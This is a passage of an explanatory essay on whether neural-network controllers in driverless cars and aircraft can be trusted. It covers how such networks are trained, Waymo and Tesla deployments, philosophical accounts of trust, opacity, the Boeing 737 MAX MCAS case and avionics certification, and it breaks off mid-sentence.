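# Trusting Opaque Neural Networks to Drive Cars and Fly Aircraft

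## Learned controllers in cars and aircraft

A learned controller steers, brakes or flies a vehicle using a neural network trained on data, rather than hand-written rules alone. Such controllers already drive paying passengers on roads. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has offered rides with nobody at the wheel in San Francisco since 2022 and in Los Angeles since 2024. Neural networks have also flown research aircraft, but airlines do not use them to fly passengers.

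Millions or billions of numbers determine a network's behaviour, and nobody can tell from them why a car braked or failed to brake. An engineer can find the line of code that determines what an ordinary program does behind a stopped bus, but can mostly only run a network and watch what it does. It is hard to discuss whether people should accept such a driver or pilot, and on what evidence, without some idea of how a network turns camera images into braking.

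### From a camera image to the brake

Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said that "milliseconds really matter" when an object appears from behind a parked car. He used this example to explain his company's design in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

The camera produces a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, and applies a cut-off, which commonly replaces any negative result with zero. In symbols, a layer turns a list of numbers *x* into a new list *h* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*), where *W* is a table of weights, *b* is a list of offsets, and *f* is the cut-off.

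One unit in such a layer might have two inputs, 0.9 and 0.2, with weights of 1.5 and −2.0 and an offset of −0.3. Its sum is 1.35 − 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.65, which it passes on. If the second input rises to 0.7, the sum falls to −0.35 and the unit passes on zero. A unit does only this arithmetic, which contains no explicit reference to children, vans or brakes.

Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger patterns built from these. Waymo's cars also carry lidar, which measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects. The software matches those distances to camera pixels to place each object in three dimensions. Programmers once decided what to record about each object, such as its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. Based on a 2024 Waymo research paper, Understanding AI suspects that the current system instead stores a list of numbers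 whose meanings were set by training. For a pedestrian, some of these numbers might encode the position of the head, arms and legs.

The last part of the network turns all this into a path, a list of points where the car should be over the next few seconds. Suppose the car is travelling at 12 metres per second (43 km/h) and the child is 20 metres ahead. The points on a good path get closer together and end after 18 metres. Stopping from speed *v* within distance *d* takes a steady deceleration of *v*²/2*d*, here 144/36, or 4 metres per second squared, which conventional control software typically converts into brake pressure. With other weights, the network could have produced evenly spaced points from the same picture, and the car would have driven on. Networks also make the opposite mistake. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (2026) reports a finding from the University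 of California, Irvine, that autonomous cars often stop dangerously for harmless objects at the roadside.

### How training sets the weights

A training procedure adjusts the network's weights automatically, and the simplest one for driving is imitation. Engineers record sensor data and what a human driver did in response. The network uses the sensor data to assign a probability to each possible action, and a formula scores how far it missed the human's choice. A common score is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the human's action. The score is about 0.1 if *p* is 0.9, and 2.3 if *p* is 0.1. Calculus then gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the score. The computer makes all these changes at once and moves to the next batch of examples. After enough rounds, the network outputs braking when a child steps out, because drivers in the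 recordings braked. Tesla uses a network trained on video of human driving, according to *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

Imitation works less well in situations the recordings rarely cover. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a driving network on recordings from Boston and tested it in a simulated Singapore, where traffic keeps left. It reached its goal in 42% of the trials. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which the network acts, a simulator computes the consequences, and a reward scores the result. The reward consisted only of plus 1 for reaching the goal, minus 0.75 for a collision, and minus 0.75 for leaving the road. The same network drove every simulated car. A penalty kept its driving close to that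 of the imitation-trained version, so that it could not earn reward by driving in ways no person would.

Success rose above 90% without any recordings of Singaporean drivers. The network had no written rule to keep left, and learned to do so from the map, the reward and a great many simulated collisions. But it was given the positions of nearby cars and lanes, in scenes nine seconds long, so the result applies to path planning and doesn't show how well a camera-based system would detect cars and lanes in Singapore.

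Companies combine the two methods on a much larger scale. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes using "teacher" networks too large to run in a car to train smaller "student" networks that can. Reinforcement learning takes place in a simulator. Another network, the Critic, searches driving logs for poor behaviour, and engineers turn what it finds into corrected examples for further training. The simulators are now largely learned as well. Waymo (2026) introduced a generative model that produces artificial camera and lidar images, and reported billions of miles of virtual driving. Baidu, which runs China's largest robotaxi service, launched a comparable system in November 2026, which The Straits Times reports can simulate up to 100,000 km of driving a day. This scale is useful, but if a simulator models cyclists wrongly, a controller trained in it can learn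 the same mistake.

### Modules or a single network

Early self-driving systems were modular. One network detected pedestrians, another tracked cars, another read traffic lights, and written rules used their outputs to plan a path. Tesla replaced the modules with an end-to-end controller, one trained network that maps sensor data to a planned path or to commands. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, granted that modules had been much easier to debug but said that "codifying human values was really difficult". Wayve, a British company, has trained a single network for the whole driving task since it was founded.

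Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov pointed out that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, in which the error signal runs back from the final output through every part of the network. A system with separate parts can still be trained this way, and Waymo's is. It has a fast network that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, a slower vision-language model (a network that handles images and text together) for unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle, and a decoder that combines their outputs into a path.

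Waymo's design differs in that it also produces a readable list of objects and road features along the way, and a separate layer checks each path before the car follows it. Engineers can compare the list with what was in the street. A network that runs straight from pixels to steering has no such intermediate output to check, which is why Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) rejects that design.

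Waymo has a commercial interest in this debate, and Understanding AI suspects that both camps overstate the difference. Wayve's own diagram of its supposedly pure system includes a "safety expert sub-system". Waymo's checking layer enforces hard limits taken from physics and traffic law, but Waymo describes that layer as AI-based too.

### Automation levels and the operating domain

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts automated cars into levels from 0 to 5 by how the car and the person divide the driving. The levels apply equally to learned and hand-written software.

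| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help at most | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drives, with that help |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout and stays responsible |
| 3 | Drives itself in limited conditions | May look away, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Drives itself in limited conditions and brings itself to a safe stop | Nothing, within those conditions |
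| 5 | Drives itself wherever a person could | Nothing |

Robotaxis are Level 4, and no company sells Level 5. The step from Level 2 to Level 4 is large because a Level 2 system can make frequent mistakes as long as the driver catches them, while a Level 4 system can't rely on a driver. Waymo calls the idea of improving a driver-assistance system until it needs no driver "a false summit". Tesla is taking this approach to its robotaxis.

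The "limited conditions" of Level 4 are the controller's operating domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and traffic in which it is meant to work. Part of a domain is a geographic boundary. In November 2026 Waymo added Torrance, El Segundo and Manhattan Beach to its 210-square-mile Los Angeles area, but riders still could not call a car to the city's main airport, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026).

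The domain in which driverless cars may operate can also shrink. Waymo began driverless service on California freeways in November 2025. It paused freeway rides in May 2026 after cars had driven into construction sites, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June, and resumed freeway rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed work site on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, an Associated Press report in The Straits Times. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from all state freeways on 11 November. Waymo then also restricted freeway driving in its other markets, but kept operating on ordinary streets.

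### Verification and validation

Those freeway incidents illustrate the difference between verification and validation, which engineers distinguish but everyday speech does not. Verification is checking that a system meets its written requirements. Validation is checking that the system, and the requirements themselves, are adequate for real use. Suppose one requirement is that a car shall not enter a lane closed off by cones. Engineers could verify this with thousands of coned lanes on test tracks and in simulation, and the car could pass every time. But the requirement would not cover a patrol car weaving across the lanes to hold back traffic, and only validation could reveal that omission.

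*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes a similar distinction in aviation, found in the "Overarching Properties" that a working group developed with NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration. "Correctness" means the implementation matches the behaviour its designers defined, which is close to verification. "Intent" means the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what people want, which is close to validation. A third property, "innocuity", means anything in the system beyond the defined behaviour must have no unacceptable effect.

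A learned controller disrupts this scheme because recordings and rewards replace much of the written definition. No document specifies what a child looks like from every angle in every light. Engineers therefore have less text to verify the controller against and must rely more on validation.

### Who runs driverless cars at the end of 2026

Waymo operates in 15 US cities. Earlier in the year it reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week (TechCrunch, cited in UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). It has also disclosed more than most companies about what its system learns. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) lists the system's inputs as camera, lidar and radar data, text prompts and the car's own recent history, and its outputs as driving actions and predictions about other road users.

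Tesla runs cars with no safety monitor aboard in seven cities, the seventh being Fort Worth, which joined on 2 November, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). The cars include ordinary Model Ys and Cybercabs, which are two-seaters without a steering wheel or pedals. Cybercabs began paid rides in Austin in September and in Dallas in November, and Miami was due on 10 December, according to the enthusiast site Teslarati's *Welcome to Vice City* (2026). Right after the Cybercab's launch, federal regulators opened a query into how Tesla had certified it, as the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* reported. Tesla has begun inviting private buyers to order a Cybercab at $29,990, but the car will drive only inside the areas Tesla's robotaxis serve.

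Fleet sizes are hard to determine. Texas had 1,507 Tesla and 1,321 Waymo vehicles registered for driverless operation in mid-November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), but a registered car may not be carrying passengers.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, runs a paid ride service in Las Vegas with vehicles that also lack driver's controls. Baidu's Apollo Go runs driverless cars in China and Dubai. Xpeng, a Chinese carmaker, announced in late November that its robotaxis now carry passengers with the driver's seat empty, according to the state-run Global Times' *Chinese companies make new progress in driverless taxi development* (2026). Pony.ai and Toyota opened a fully driverless commercial service in Guangzhou the same month. RTTNews' *Pony AI, Toyota Launch BZ4X Robotaxi In Guangzhou* (2026) lists features such as Bluetooth unlocking, a voice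 assistant, entertainment and climate control, but the list doesn't cover how the car's braking is controlled.

Far more people use learned driving software under supervision. Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), now in version 15, and for some years General Motors and Ford have sold hands-free highway systems that the driver must oversee. In China, 70.5% of new passenger cars had Level 2 functions by July 2026, according to a ministry official quoted by the Global Times. Level 3 is rarer. A fleet of Arcfox cars from the Chinese maker BAIC had covered just over 150,000 km by mid-October.

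### Aircraft

Airliners have had automatic control for decades, but ordinary autopilots and fly-by-wire computers follow rules written by engineers, not learned from data. A simplified height-holding autopilot sets the elevator, the hinged surface that pitches the nose up or down, by a formula such as *k*₁ × (target height − actual height) − *k*₂ × climb rate. An engineer chose *k*₁ and *k*₂ from a model of how the aircraft responds and can justify each value. In a fly-by-wire aircraft such as the Airbus A320, in service since 1988, the pilot's stick sends an electrical signal to computers, which work out how to move the control surfaces. The computers can override the pilot by blocking a command that would stall the aircraft, but they do so by rules that people wrote.

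Aviation has been much slower than the car industry to adopt machine learning. In November 2024, Luettig and colleagues reported that commercial aircraft carried no AI components, "even in entertainment or ground systems". Nearly two years later, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described cockpit systems being demonstrated in Cologne while the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) was still working towards specific requirements for them. By the end of 2026, no approval of a learned component for an airliner was publicly known. A minor function on a smaller aircraft could have been approved without publicity, but the certification of a neural network to command the control surfaces would have been major news.

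Part of the reason is that the two industries gather evidence differently. Luettig and colleagues write that carmakers have relied on millions of hours on the road with a human ready to step in. Aircraft makers must provide assurance before service begins, and the worse a failure could be, the more assurance they must provide. The three researchers applied the aircraft requirements to a small network that uses a wire's electrical response to recognise which type of LED lamp is attached. Mistaking another device for a lamp might lead the system to start a fire, so they classed that error as "catastrophic". They concluded that emergency lighting would require duplicates of parts of the system, built to a different design, so that no single fault could put out all the lamps.

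## What it means to trust a controller

Most airline passengers would say they trust the aircraft they board, though few know how anyone tested its emergency lighting or flight computers. "Trust" can mean several things, and the evidence people should ask for depends on which meaning they have in mind.

### Reliance, trust and warrant

Reliance is acting on the expectation that something will work, even if that expectation is uncertain or unjustified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, many philosophers follow Richard Holton, who held that relying on something to happen means only planning as if it will. A commuter who books a robotaxi to get to a job interview relies on it, even if she has doubts.

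Most philosophers think trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what else it requires. Annette Baier argues in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that it requires relying on the other person's goodwill. Her first definition of trust was "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or lack of goodwill. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. Baier writes that if he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them but would not have let them down, because they had counted on his habits and not on his goodwill. People can also keep relying on others after they stop trusting them. After someone has poisoned food in the local shop, customers with nowhere else to go will keep buying there, but warily.

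People trust strangers without supposing that those strangers wish them well, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Some philosophers therefore replace goodwill with a moral commitment or an obligation in their accounts of trust. This change matters for machines, because a machine without feelings might still have something like an obligation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses in which trust can be warranted. Trust is justified if it is rational, for instance because it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded if the trusted party is trustworthy. A passenger who has read years of clean safety data may be justified in trusting a car with an undiscovered brake fault, though that trust is not well-grounded. Before a controller enters service, people can ask only for justification, so in practice warranted trust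 is trust based on evidence about whether the system will do what is needed.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and two colleagues, 2020) offers a way to check whether trust in a model is warranted. It defines a contract as the behaviour a person expects of the system. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it, and a person's trust is warranted if that capability causes the trust. To test this, researchers could measure how much people trust a model, make the model worse, and measure again. If trust stays the same, it came from something else, such as a polished screen. Trust can fail this test even when the model is excellent. A rider who trusts a robotaxi for its pleasant voice and clean seats may be safe, but her trust is unwarranted because it would stay the same if a software update made the car drive worse.

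The contract has to be specific enough to check. Engineers can check that a car "stops for pedestrians on dry city streets in daylight, at up to 50 km/h", but not that it "drives safely". Jacovi and Miller count the context as part of the contract, since a model may do well on cases that resemble its training data and badly on others. For a driving controller, much of that context is its operating domain.

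### Whether people can trust a machine at all

In 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI called for "trustworthy AI". Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) objects that AI is not the kind of thing anyone can trust. People can have confidence in a self-driving car, believe it competent and be vulnerable to it. But Ryan argues that the car can't betray them, because it feels no goodwill towards them and can't be held morally responsible. When a lift is out of order, people feel disappointed, not betrayed, and Ryan puts AI in the same category, however complicated it is. He would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI".

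Ryan's worry is partly practical. If a highly automated car crashes because of a fault in its decision-making, he thinks it would be absurd for the manufacturer to disclaim responsibility on the grounds that the car acted autonomously. Saying that people trust the car makes that excuse easier, because it implies that the car is the party that failed.

Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, defend the opposite view. They hold that being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations, and that things with functions have a kind of obligation. A heart should pump blood, and a satnav should give an accurate route when it is working normally in normal conditions. They borrow Katherine Hawley's example of a colleague who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. Others can predict that he will bring them tomorrow, but they have no right to feel betrayed if he doesn't. Passengers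 do have a right to expect a car to brake, because braking is part of its function. If this kind of expectation separates trust from reliance, people can trust cars.

Kelp and Simion also appeal to ordinary speech, in which people say they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old one that hasn't passed a safety test in years. And people may refuse to rely on a machine they don't trust, so telling them they need only rely on it may not persuade them to use it.

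A difficulty for this view is that a machine can have the wrong function. Critics pointed out that YouTube's recommender system could do what its designers built it to do and still spread conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion reply that it would then be trustworthy at keeping people watching, but not at preventing conspiracy theories. By the same reasoning, a robotaxi designed only to deliver passengers quickly could be trustworthy at that and yet endanger cyclists. Somebody still has to decide what the car should be for, which is a matter of validation.

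Some philosophers take positions in between. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Karen Jones, whose goodwill account Ryan draws on, wrote in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial". Her wording would allow trust in some future machine. In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) would keep the word "trust" for AI but treat it as a different notion from trust between people, though the two share a core.

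For cars and aircraft, this dispute affects who answers for a failure more than it affects the evidence. Ryan and his critics would have to use the same tests to check whether a car stops for children. The company behind the car decides when to release new software, which roads to use and what to publish about crashes, and it could abuse that discretion. People can reasonably ask Waymo or Airbus for honesty and goodwill, but they need the software to perform well. In the sense that matters for safety, trusting a controller means relying on it with good evidence for doing so.

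### A lift, a taxi and a pedestrian

A lift passenger relies on the lift without knowing how its brakes work. Her ignorance does no harm, because an engineer understands the brakes and an inspector has checked them. Jacovi and Miller call this trust "by proxy", where an expert's opinion gives non-experts grounds for trust. A robotaxi passenger also relies on a machine she doesn't understand, but experts can't tell from the network's weights why the car braked either. Most passengers understand neither machine, so the opacity that matters is opacity to experts.

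Baier lists drivers, pilots and doctors among the people we trust with our bodily safety. A taxi passenger lets the driver judge lanes and gaps in traffic, and counts on him not to drink or read messages at the wheel. If he does, he betrays her. In a driverless taxi she is still vulnerable, but nobody in the car can betray her, and any complaint she has after a crash has to be against a company.

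The pedestrian never agreed to share the road with either vehicle. Baier's closest case is a woman who glances at the few people in dark library stacks, judges them harmless and walks in, trusting them to leave her alone. Baier's *Response to Olli Lagerspetz* (1997) explains that "accepted" vulnerability need not begin with a voluntary act of acceptance. So her account can cover someone who walks past a robotaxi without thinking about it, at least if the trust is in the people who put it there.

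Jacovi and Miller's definition, on which a person who distrusts a system does not accept vulnerability to it, fits a passenger better than a frightened pedestrian. A passenger who distrusts robotaxis can take the bus, but the pedestrian still has to cross the road, and her distrust may not protect her even if it is well founded. Whether anyone may expose her to that risk is a question about consent that a definition of trust can't answer.

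### Different parties need different evidence

A loan officer and a loan applicant may depend on the same credit-scoring model, but Jacovi and Miller point out that they face different risks. The officer may lend to someone who defaults, and the applicant may be refused a loan she deserves. Driverless cars also expose different people to different risks.

A passenger deciding whether to take a trip needs to know the chance of harm on trips like hers, preferably from someone other than the company selling the ride. If the chance of a death were one in ten million per trip, she could reasonably ignore it, but a regulator has to consider all the trips together. At 500,000 rides a week, about what Waymo reported in 2026, there would be 26 million trips and two or three deaths a year. The regulator also decides on behalf of people who will never read the test results, so it has to judge whether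 the tests were any good, which requires data the company might prefer to keep private.

The operator, meaning the fleet company or airline, needs to know where failures cluster. Jacovi and Miller imagine a model that is right only half the time, but predictably right on certain kinds of case. Such a model is more useful than one with the same score that errs at random, because people know when to use it. If an operator learns that a controller struggles with coned-off lanes, which it could not learn from an average crash rate, it can keep the controller away from roadworks.

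A bystander needs injury figures for people outside the car. Total injuries could fall because passengers were better protected, even while the cars hit more pedestrians. Bystanders can rarely collect these figures themselves, so they depend on the regulator to demand them.

### Calibrated trust

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Someone may trust an automatic system but have no time to switch it on. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Over-trust can lead people to misuse a system, and distrust can lead them to leave a good one unused.

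Their example of over-trust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of under-trust comes from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes the equivalent in a car, a distrustful driver who keeps control even though the automation could drive more safely.

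Trust can also be too coarse. Lee and See use "resolution" for how closely trust follows differences in capability. If someone is equally relaxed in a Level 2 and a Level 4 car, her trust has poor resolution. This is dangerous in the Level 2 car, where she is supposed to be watching the road. "Specificity" is how far trust is tied to particular functions. For example, a rider might trust Waymo's cars on city streets but not on freeways.

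Lee and See write that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand completely. With most machines, passengers can defer to someone who understands the machine better than they do. Critics of opaque controllers doubt that anyone understands a neural network well enough to say how much people should trust it.

### The argument from opacity

Their case against these controllers has three premises:

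1. The neural network that controls the vehicle is opaque: nobody has a description of its inner workings from which to predict or justify its behaviour.
2. Nobody can adequately validate what is opaque.
3. Lives should not depend on anything that nobody has adequately validated.

Therefore, people should not accept such controllers.

The conclusion follows only if lives depend on the network, an assumption missing from the premises. Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. Jacovi and Miller distinguish two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from following how a system reaches its decisions and finding the reasoning sound, as a patient might trust a doctor who cites respectable studies. Extrinsic trust comes from results, such as a doctor's long history of correct diagnoses. Anyone who accepts the second premise must think results alone can never warrant trust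 in a controller.

In Jacovi and Miller's analysis, extrinsic trust is trust in the evaluation scheme, and it is warranted only if the test cases match the cases the system will meet later. Nobody has a list of everything that will happen on a road. An engineer who understands a lift's cable can calculate how it will behave under a load that nobody has tried. With a neural network, she has test results but much less basis for predicting what it will do in cases the tests didn't cover.

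One reply is that a network may be only partly opaque. Waymo's system produces a readable list of objects, which may be enough to validate some of the car's behaviour even though engineers can't follow every step that led to it.

Another reply is to accept that the network is opaque and base trust on tests, miles driven without a crash, or a mathematical proof about its outputs, rather than on understanding how it works. That evidence has to cover the rare situations in which people die as well as the common ones.

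Engineers can also try to remove the dependence on the network. If a simpler system that they understand can stop the car or take over the aircraft before the network does harm, lives depend on the simpler system instead. This hardly justifies trusting the network. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the more people monitor and constrain someone, the less they trust that person. But it could make the vehicle acceptable, provided the simpler system detects danger in time.

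Finally, the same premises may also rule out human drivers. Nobody can read a taxi driver's neurons, and a driving examiner mostly watches what a candidate does. Anyone who accepts the argument must either reject human drivers too or explain why a person is easier to validate than a network. If no such explanation succeeds, the second premise is too strong. Rejecting that premise would still not show that any particular controller drives well.

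## What is opaque about a neural network and why that hampers validation

Whether anyone can adequately validate an opaque controller depends partly on why it is opaque. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons people can't see how an algorithm reaches its results: a company may keep the algorithm secret, the people it affects may lack the training to read it, or the calculation may be so large and so unlike human reasoning that even its makers can't follow it.

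A regulator can overcome secrecy by demanding the code and lack of expertise by hiring engineers to read it, but the network's complexity would remain an obstacle. If Waymo handed over every weight in its system and a program to run them, the regulator's engineers would still have no explanation of why a car braked.

### What engineers can read and what they can't

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), Kathleen Creel discusses only opacity that even experts cannot overcome, and divides transparency into three levels. Functional transparency is knowing the algorithm, the general procedure that turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run of the program, including the hardware and data used.

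A simple height-holding autopilot can be transparent in all three ways: an engineer can write down its formula, point to the lines of code that compute it, and look up the heights it received on a given flight. She needs the flight records because a correct program can still fail in use. In Creel's example, cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, a fault that nobody would find by reading the code.

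Engineers can know almost everything about a single run of a neural network. If they have saved the camera images and the weights, they can replay the moment before a crash and print the output of every unit. They can also know a good deal about the structure, since the program mostly repeats multiplications and additions. Creel accepts that people could trace a smaller network's response to a picture layer by layer. If one picture took a billion multiplications, a person doing one a second would need about 32 years, and would confirm only that the numbers lead to "brake". She still would not know how much each unit contributed, or what the car would do if a child in the picture wore a different coat.

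Engineers lack functional transparency. They know exactly the training procedure that set the network's weights, but they can describe the procedure those weights now carry out only by listing them. The designer of the autopilot can justify each number in its formula. If someone asks why a weight in a driving network is 1.5, engineers can only answer that training arrived at that value while reducing the error.

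### Opacity and randomness

A trained neural network is usually opaque but not random, although people often blur the two by calling networks unpredictable. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) covers networks whose weights stay fixed in service. These networks are deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. Randomness enters during training, for example in the initial weights, and engineers can record the random seeds to repeat the training.

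If a machine fails at random one time in a hundred, running the same test thousands of times will reveal that rate, but a fixed network will give the same answer every time it is shown the same picture. Testers want to know how the network will respond to pictures they haven't tried, because nearly every picture on a road is new.

### A system of 100,000 rules

Hand-written rules can become opaque too. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that a logical system with 200 rules may be easier to understand than a 200-node Bayesian network, a probability model whose nodes often stand for things people can name. It then asks whether that would still be true with 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes.

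Suppose a car ran on 100,000 rules, each as readable as "if cones close the lane, change lanes". Rules can conflict, and 100,000 rules make about five billion pairs, too many for anyone to check by reading, so the car could surprise the people who wrote its rules. Creel describes a similar problem in climate models, which scientists build from many sub-models and hold together with "kludges", local patches that make the program work but have no basis in theory.

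The rules would still have one advantage over weights, because each rule, unlike a weight, would have an author. If the car drove into a coned-off lane, an engineer could list the rules that had applied, find the one that overrode the cone rule, and ask its author what it was for. The five billion pairs would make the car as a whole hard to predict, but people could still examine and correct the rules one at a time.

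### MCAS

Being able to read software doesn't make it safe. The Boeing 737 MAX had a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which contained no neural network. Slightly simplified, its rule was that if the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the measured angle between the wings and the oncoming air was above a limit, it would lower the aircraft's nose by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail.

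The crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019 killed 346 people. In both, a single faulty angle sensor triggered MCAS. Each aircraft had two such sensors, but Boeing designed MCAS to use only one, which violated an FAA requirement, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020).

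MCAS also activated more than 20 times in about six minutes on the Lion Air flight. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activation during development and judged it no worse than a single activation, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. When Indonesian investigators tested repeated activation in a simulator, the control column became too heavy to move after two activations that the pilot did not counter.

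Experts disagree about whether to call this a software error. Daniels (2020), in *Correctness by Construction*, found no evidence that the software had failed to meet its requirements. He thought the requirements specified unsafe behaviour, because the people who wrote them seemed to have considered only one activation. Leeham News's *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* instead blames a single mistake in the code, which made MCAS ready to act again whenever the pilot adjusted the stabiliser, when it should have waited for the angle to fall below the limit. If Daniels is right, engineers could have verified the code perfectly and still approved a dangerous aircraft, because only validation would have shown that the requirements were unsafe.

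Appicharla (2023) objects in *The Boeing 737 MAX 8 Crashes* that an analysis like Daniels's leaves out human and organisational causes. The House report supports this objection. In a 2012 simulator test, one Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to react to an unwanted activation of MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA. The chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it used one sensor or could activate repeatedly. Most 737 MAX pilots did not know MCAS existed. Molloy (2019) notes in *Lion Air Flight 610* that Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash listed nine contributing factors.

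MCAS was opaque to pilots in Burrell's first sense, secrecy, although any engineer with access could have read it. The House committee found that some Boeing engineers asked the right questions during development, but that colleagues dismissed the questions or failed to resolve them properly. After the crashes, engineers could trace the fault to particular conditions in the program and change them, so the system now switches off if the two sensors disagree. Leeham News stresses how little Boeing needed to change. If a neural network had produced the same nose-down commands, investigators could have replayed the flight and seen the false angle go in and the command come out, but they would have found no reset condition to correct.

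### How engineers check avionics software

Aviation authorities accept DO-178C as guidance for approving aircraft software. Its method depends on tracing every part of a program to a reason for having it.

Engineers start with the aircraft, listing what each function does, how it could fail and how bad the result would be. Durand and colleagues give examples for an aircraft that lands by camera. A wrong pitch angle could be catastrophic, so its permitted probability is one in a billion per approach. Failing to detect the runway is less serious in their design because other equipment would catch the failure, so the limit is one in ten thousand.

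Engineers then refine the requirements until they have what NASA researcher Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, calls an actionable specification. In Goodloe's logical form, if a condition *ψ* holds when the system starts running, the system must finish in a state where *φ* is true. For a program like MCAS, *ψ* could be "flaps up, autopilot off, angle above the limit" and *φ* "the stabiliser has moved nose-down by the set amount". Anyone can use this specification to tell whether a given result is right.

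Programmers write code to meet the specification, and the team records which lines meet which requirement, which tests check those lines, and the results. The records have to trace every requirement to code and all code back to a requirement, since code that serves no requirement should not be there.

Finally, the team measures how thoroughly the tests exercised the code. The most critical software needs "modified condition/decision coverage". The tests must make every decision come out both true and false, and show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The MCAS rule's three conditions have eight true-or-false combinations, but four tests are enough. In one, all three conditions are true and the stabiliser moves. In each of the other three, a different condition is false and the stabiliser stays still.

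The original MCAS rule could pass all four. Coverage measures how well the tests exercise the code that exists, so it would not reveal that nobody had written a comparison with the second sensor. But coverage can expose a line that no test has run, or a condition that has no effect, and an engineer can then ask why it is there.

### Where the method breaks down for a network

Goodloe asks what would count as a specification of a hummingbird. A pedestrian is no easier to specify. "An upright figure on two legs" leaves out a wheelchair user and a crouching child, and includes a shop dummy. Engineers can write "detect every pedestrian within 50 metres", but they can't turn "pedestrian" into a condition on pixels that covers every case. Instead, they use a large collection of labelled pictures, which doesn't define the right answer for a picture outside it.

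This difficulty comes from the task as much as from the network. A programmer who tried to write a pedestrian detector by hand would face it too. An opaque network may also do a job that engineers can specify well. Goodloe's example is ACAS Xu, which tells aircraft how to avoid collisions. Engineers know how to build such a system by conventional means, so they can specify what a network version should do and check it, in some cases by mathematical proof. Opacity therefore doesn't always prevent validation. It hampers validation most when the task also lacks a specification, as when a car interprets camera images of a street.

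Engineers can't trace requirements to a neural network's parameters as they would to lines of code. Durand and colleagues point out that a network may have millions of parameters, and that different subsets of them matter for different inputs, so nobody can follow the effect of one parameter on the result. Nor did anyone derive the parameters from a requirement or from physics. Engineers can instead trace the data by recording which pictures they used for training and which conditions those pictures cover. This helps them find gaps in the data, but they still can't show that the network has no unwanted function, which they could do for a program by removing every line without a purpose.

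Coverage becomes almost empty. One picture can run nearly every line of the program that does the multiplying, so researchers have proposed counting units instead: a test set is complete when it has switched every unit on. Goodloe calls this easy to achieve and "not very meaningful". A network small enough to check by hand illustrates why. Let *x* be the brightness of a pedestrian's coat, from 0 to 1, and let the car brake if this score is above zero:

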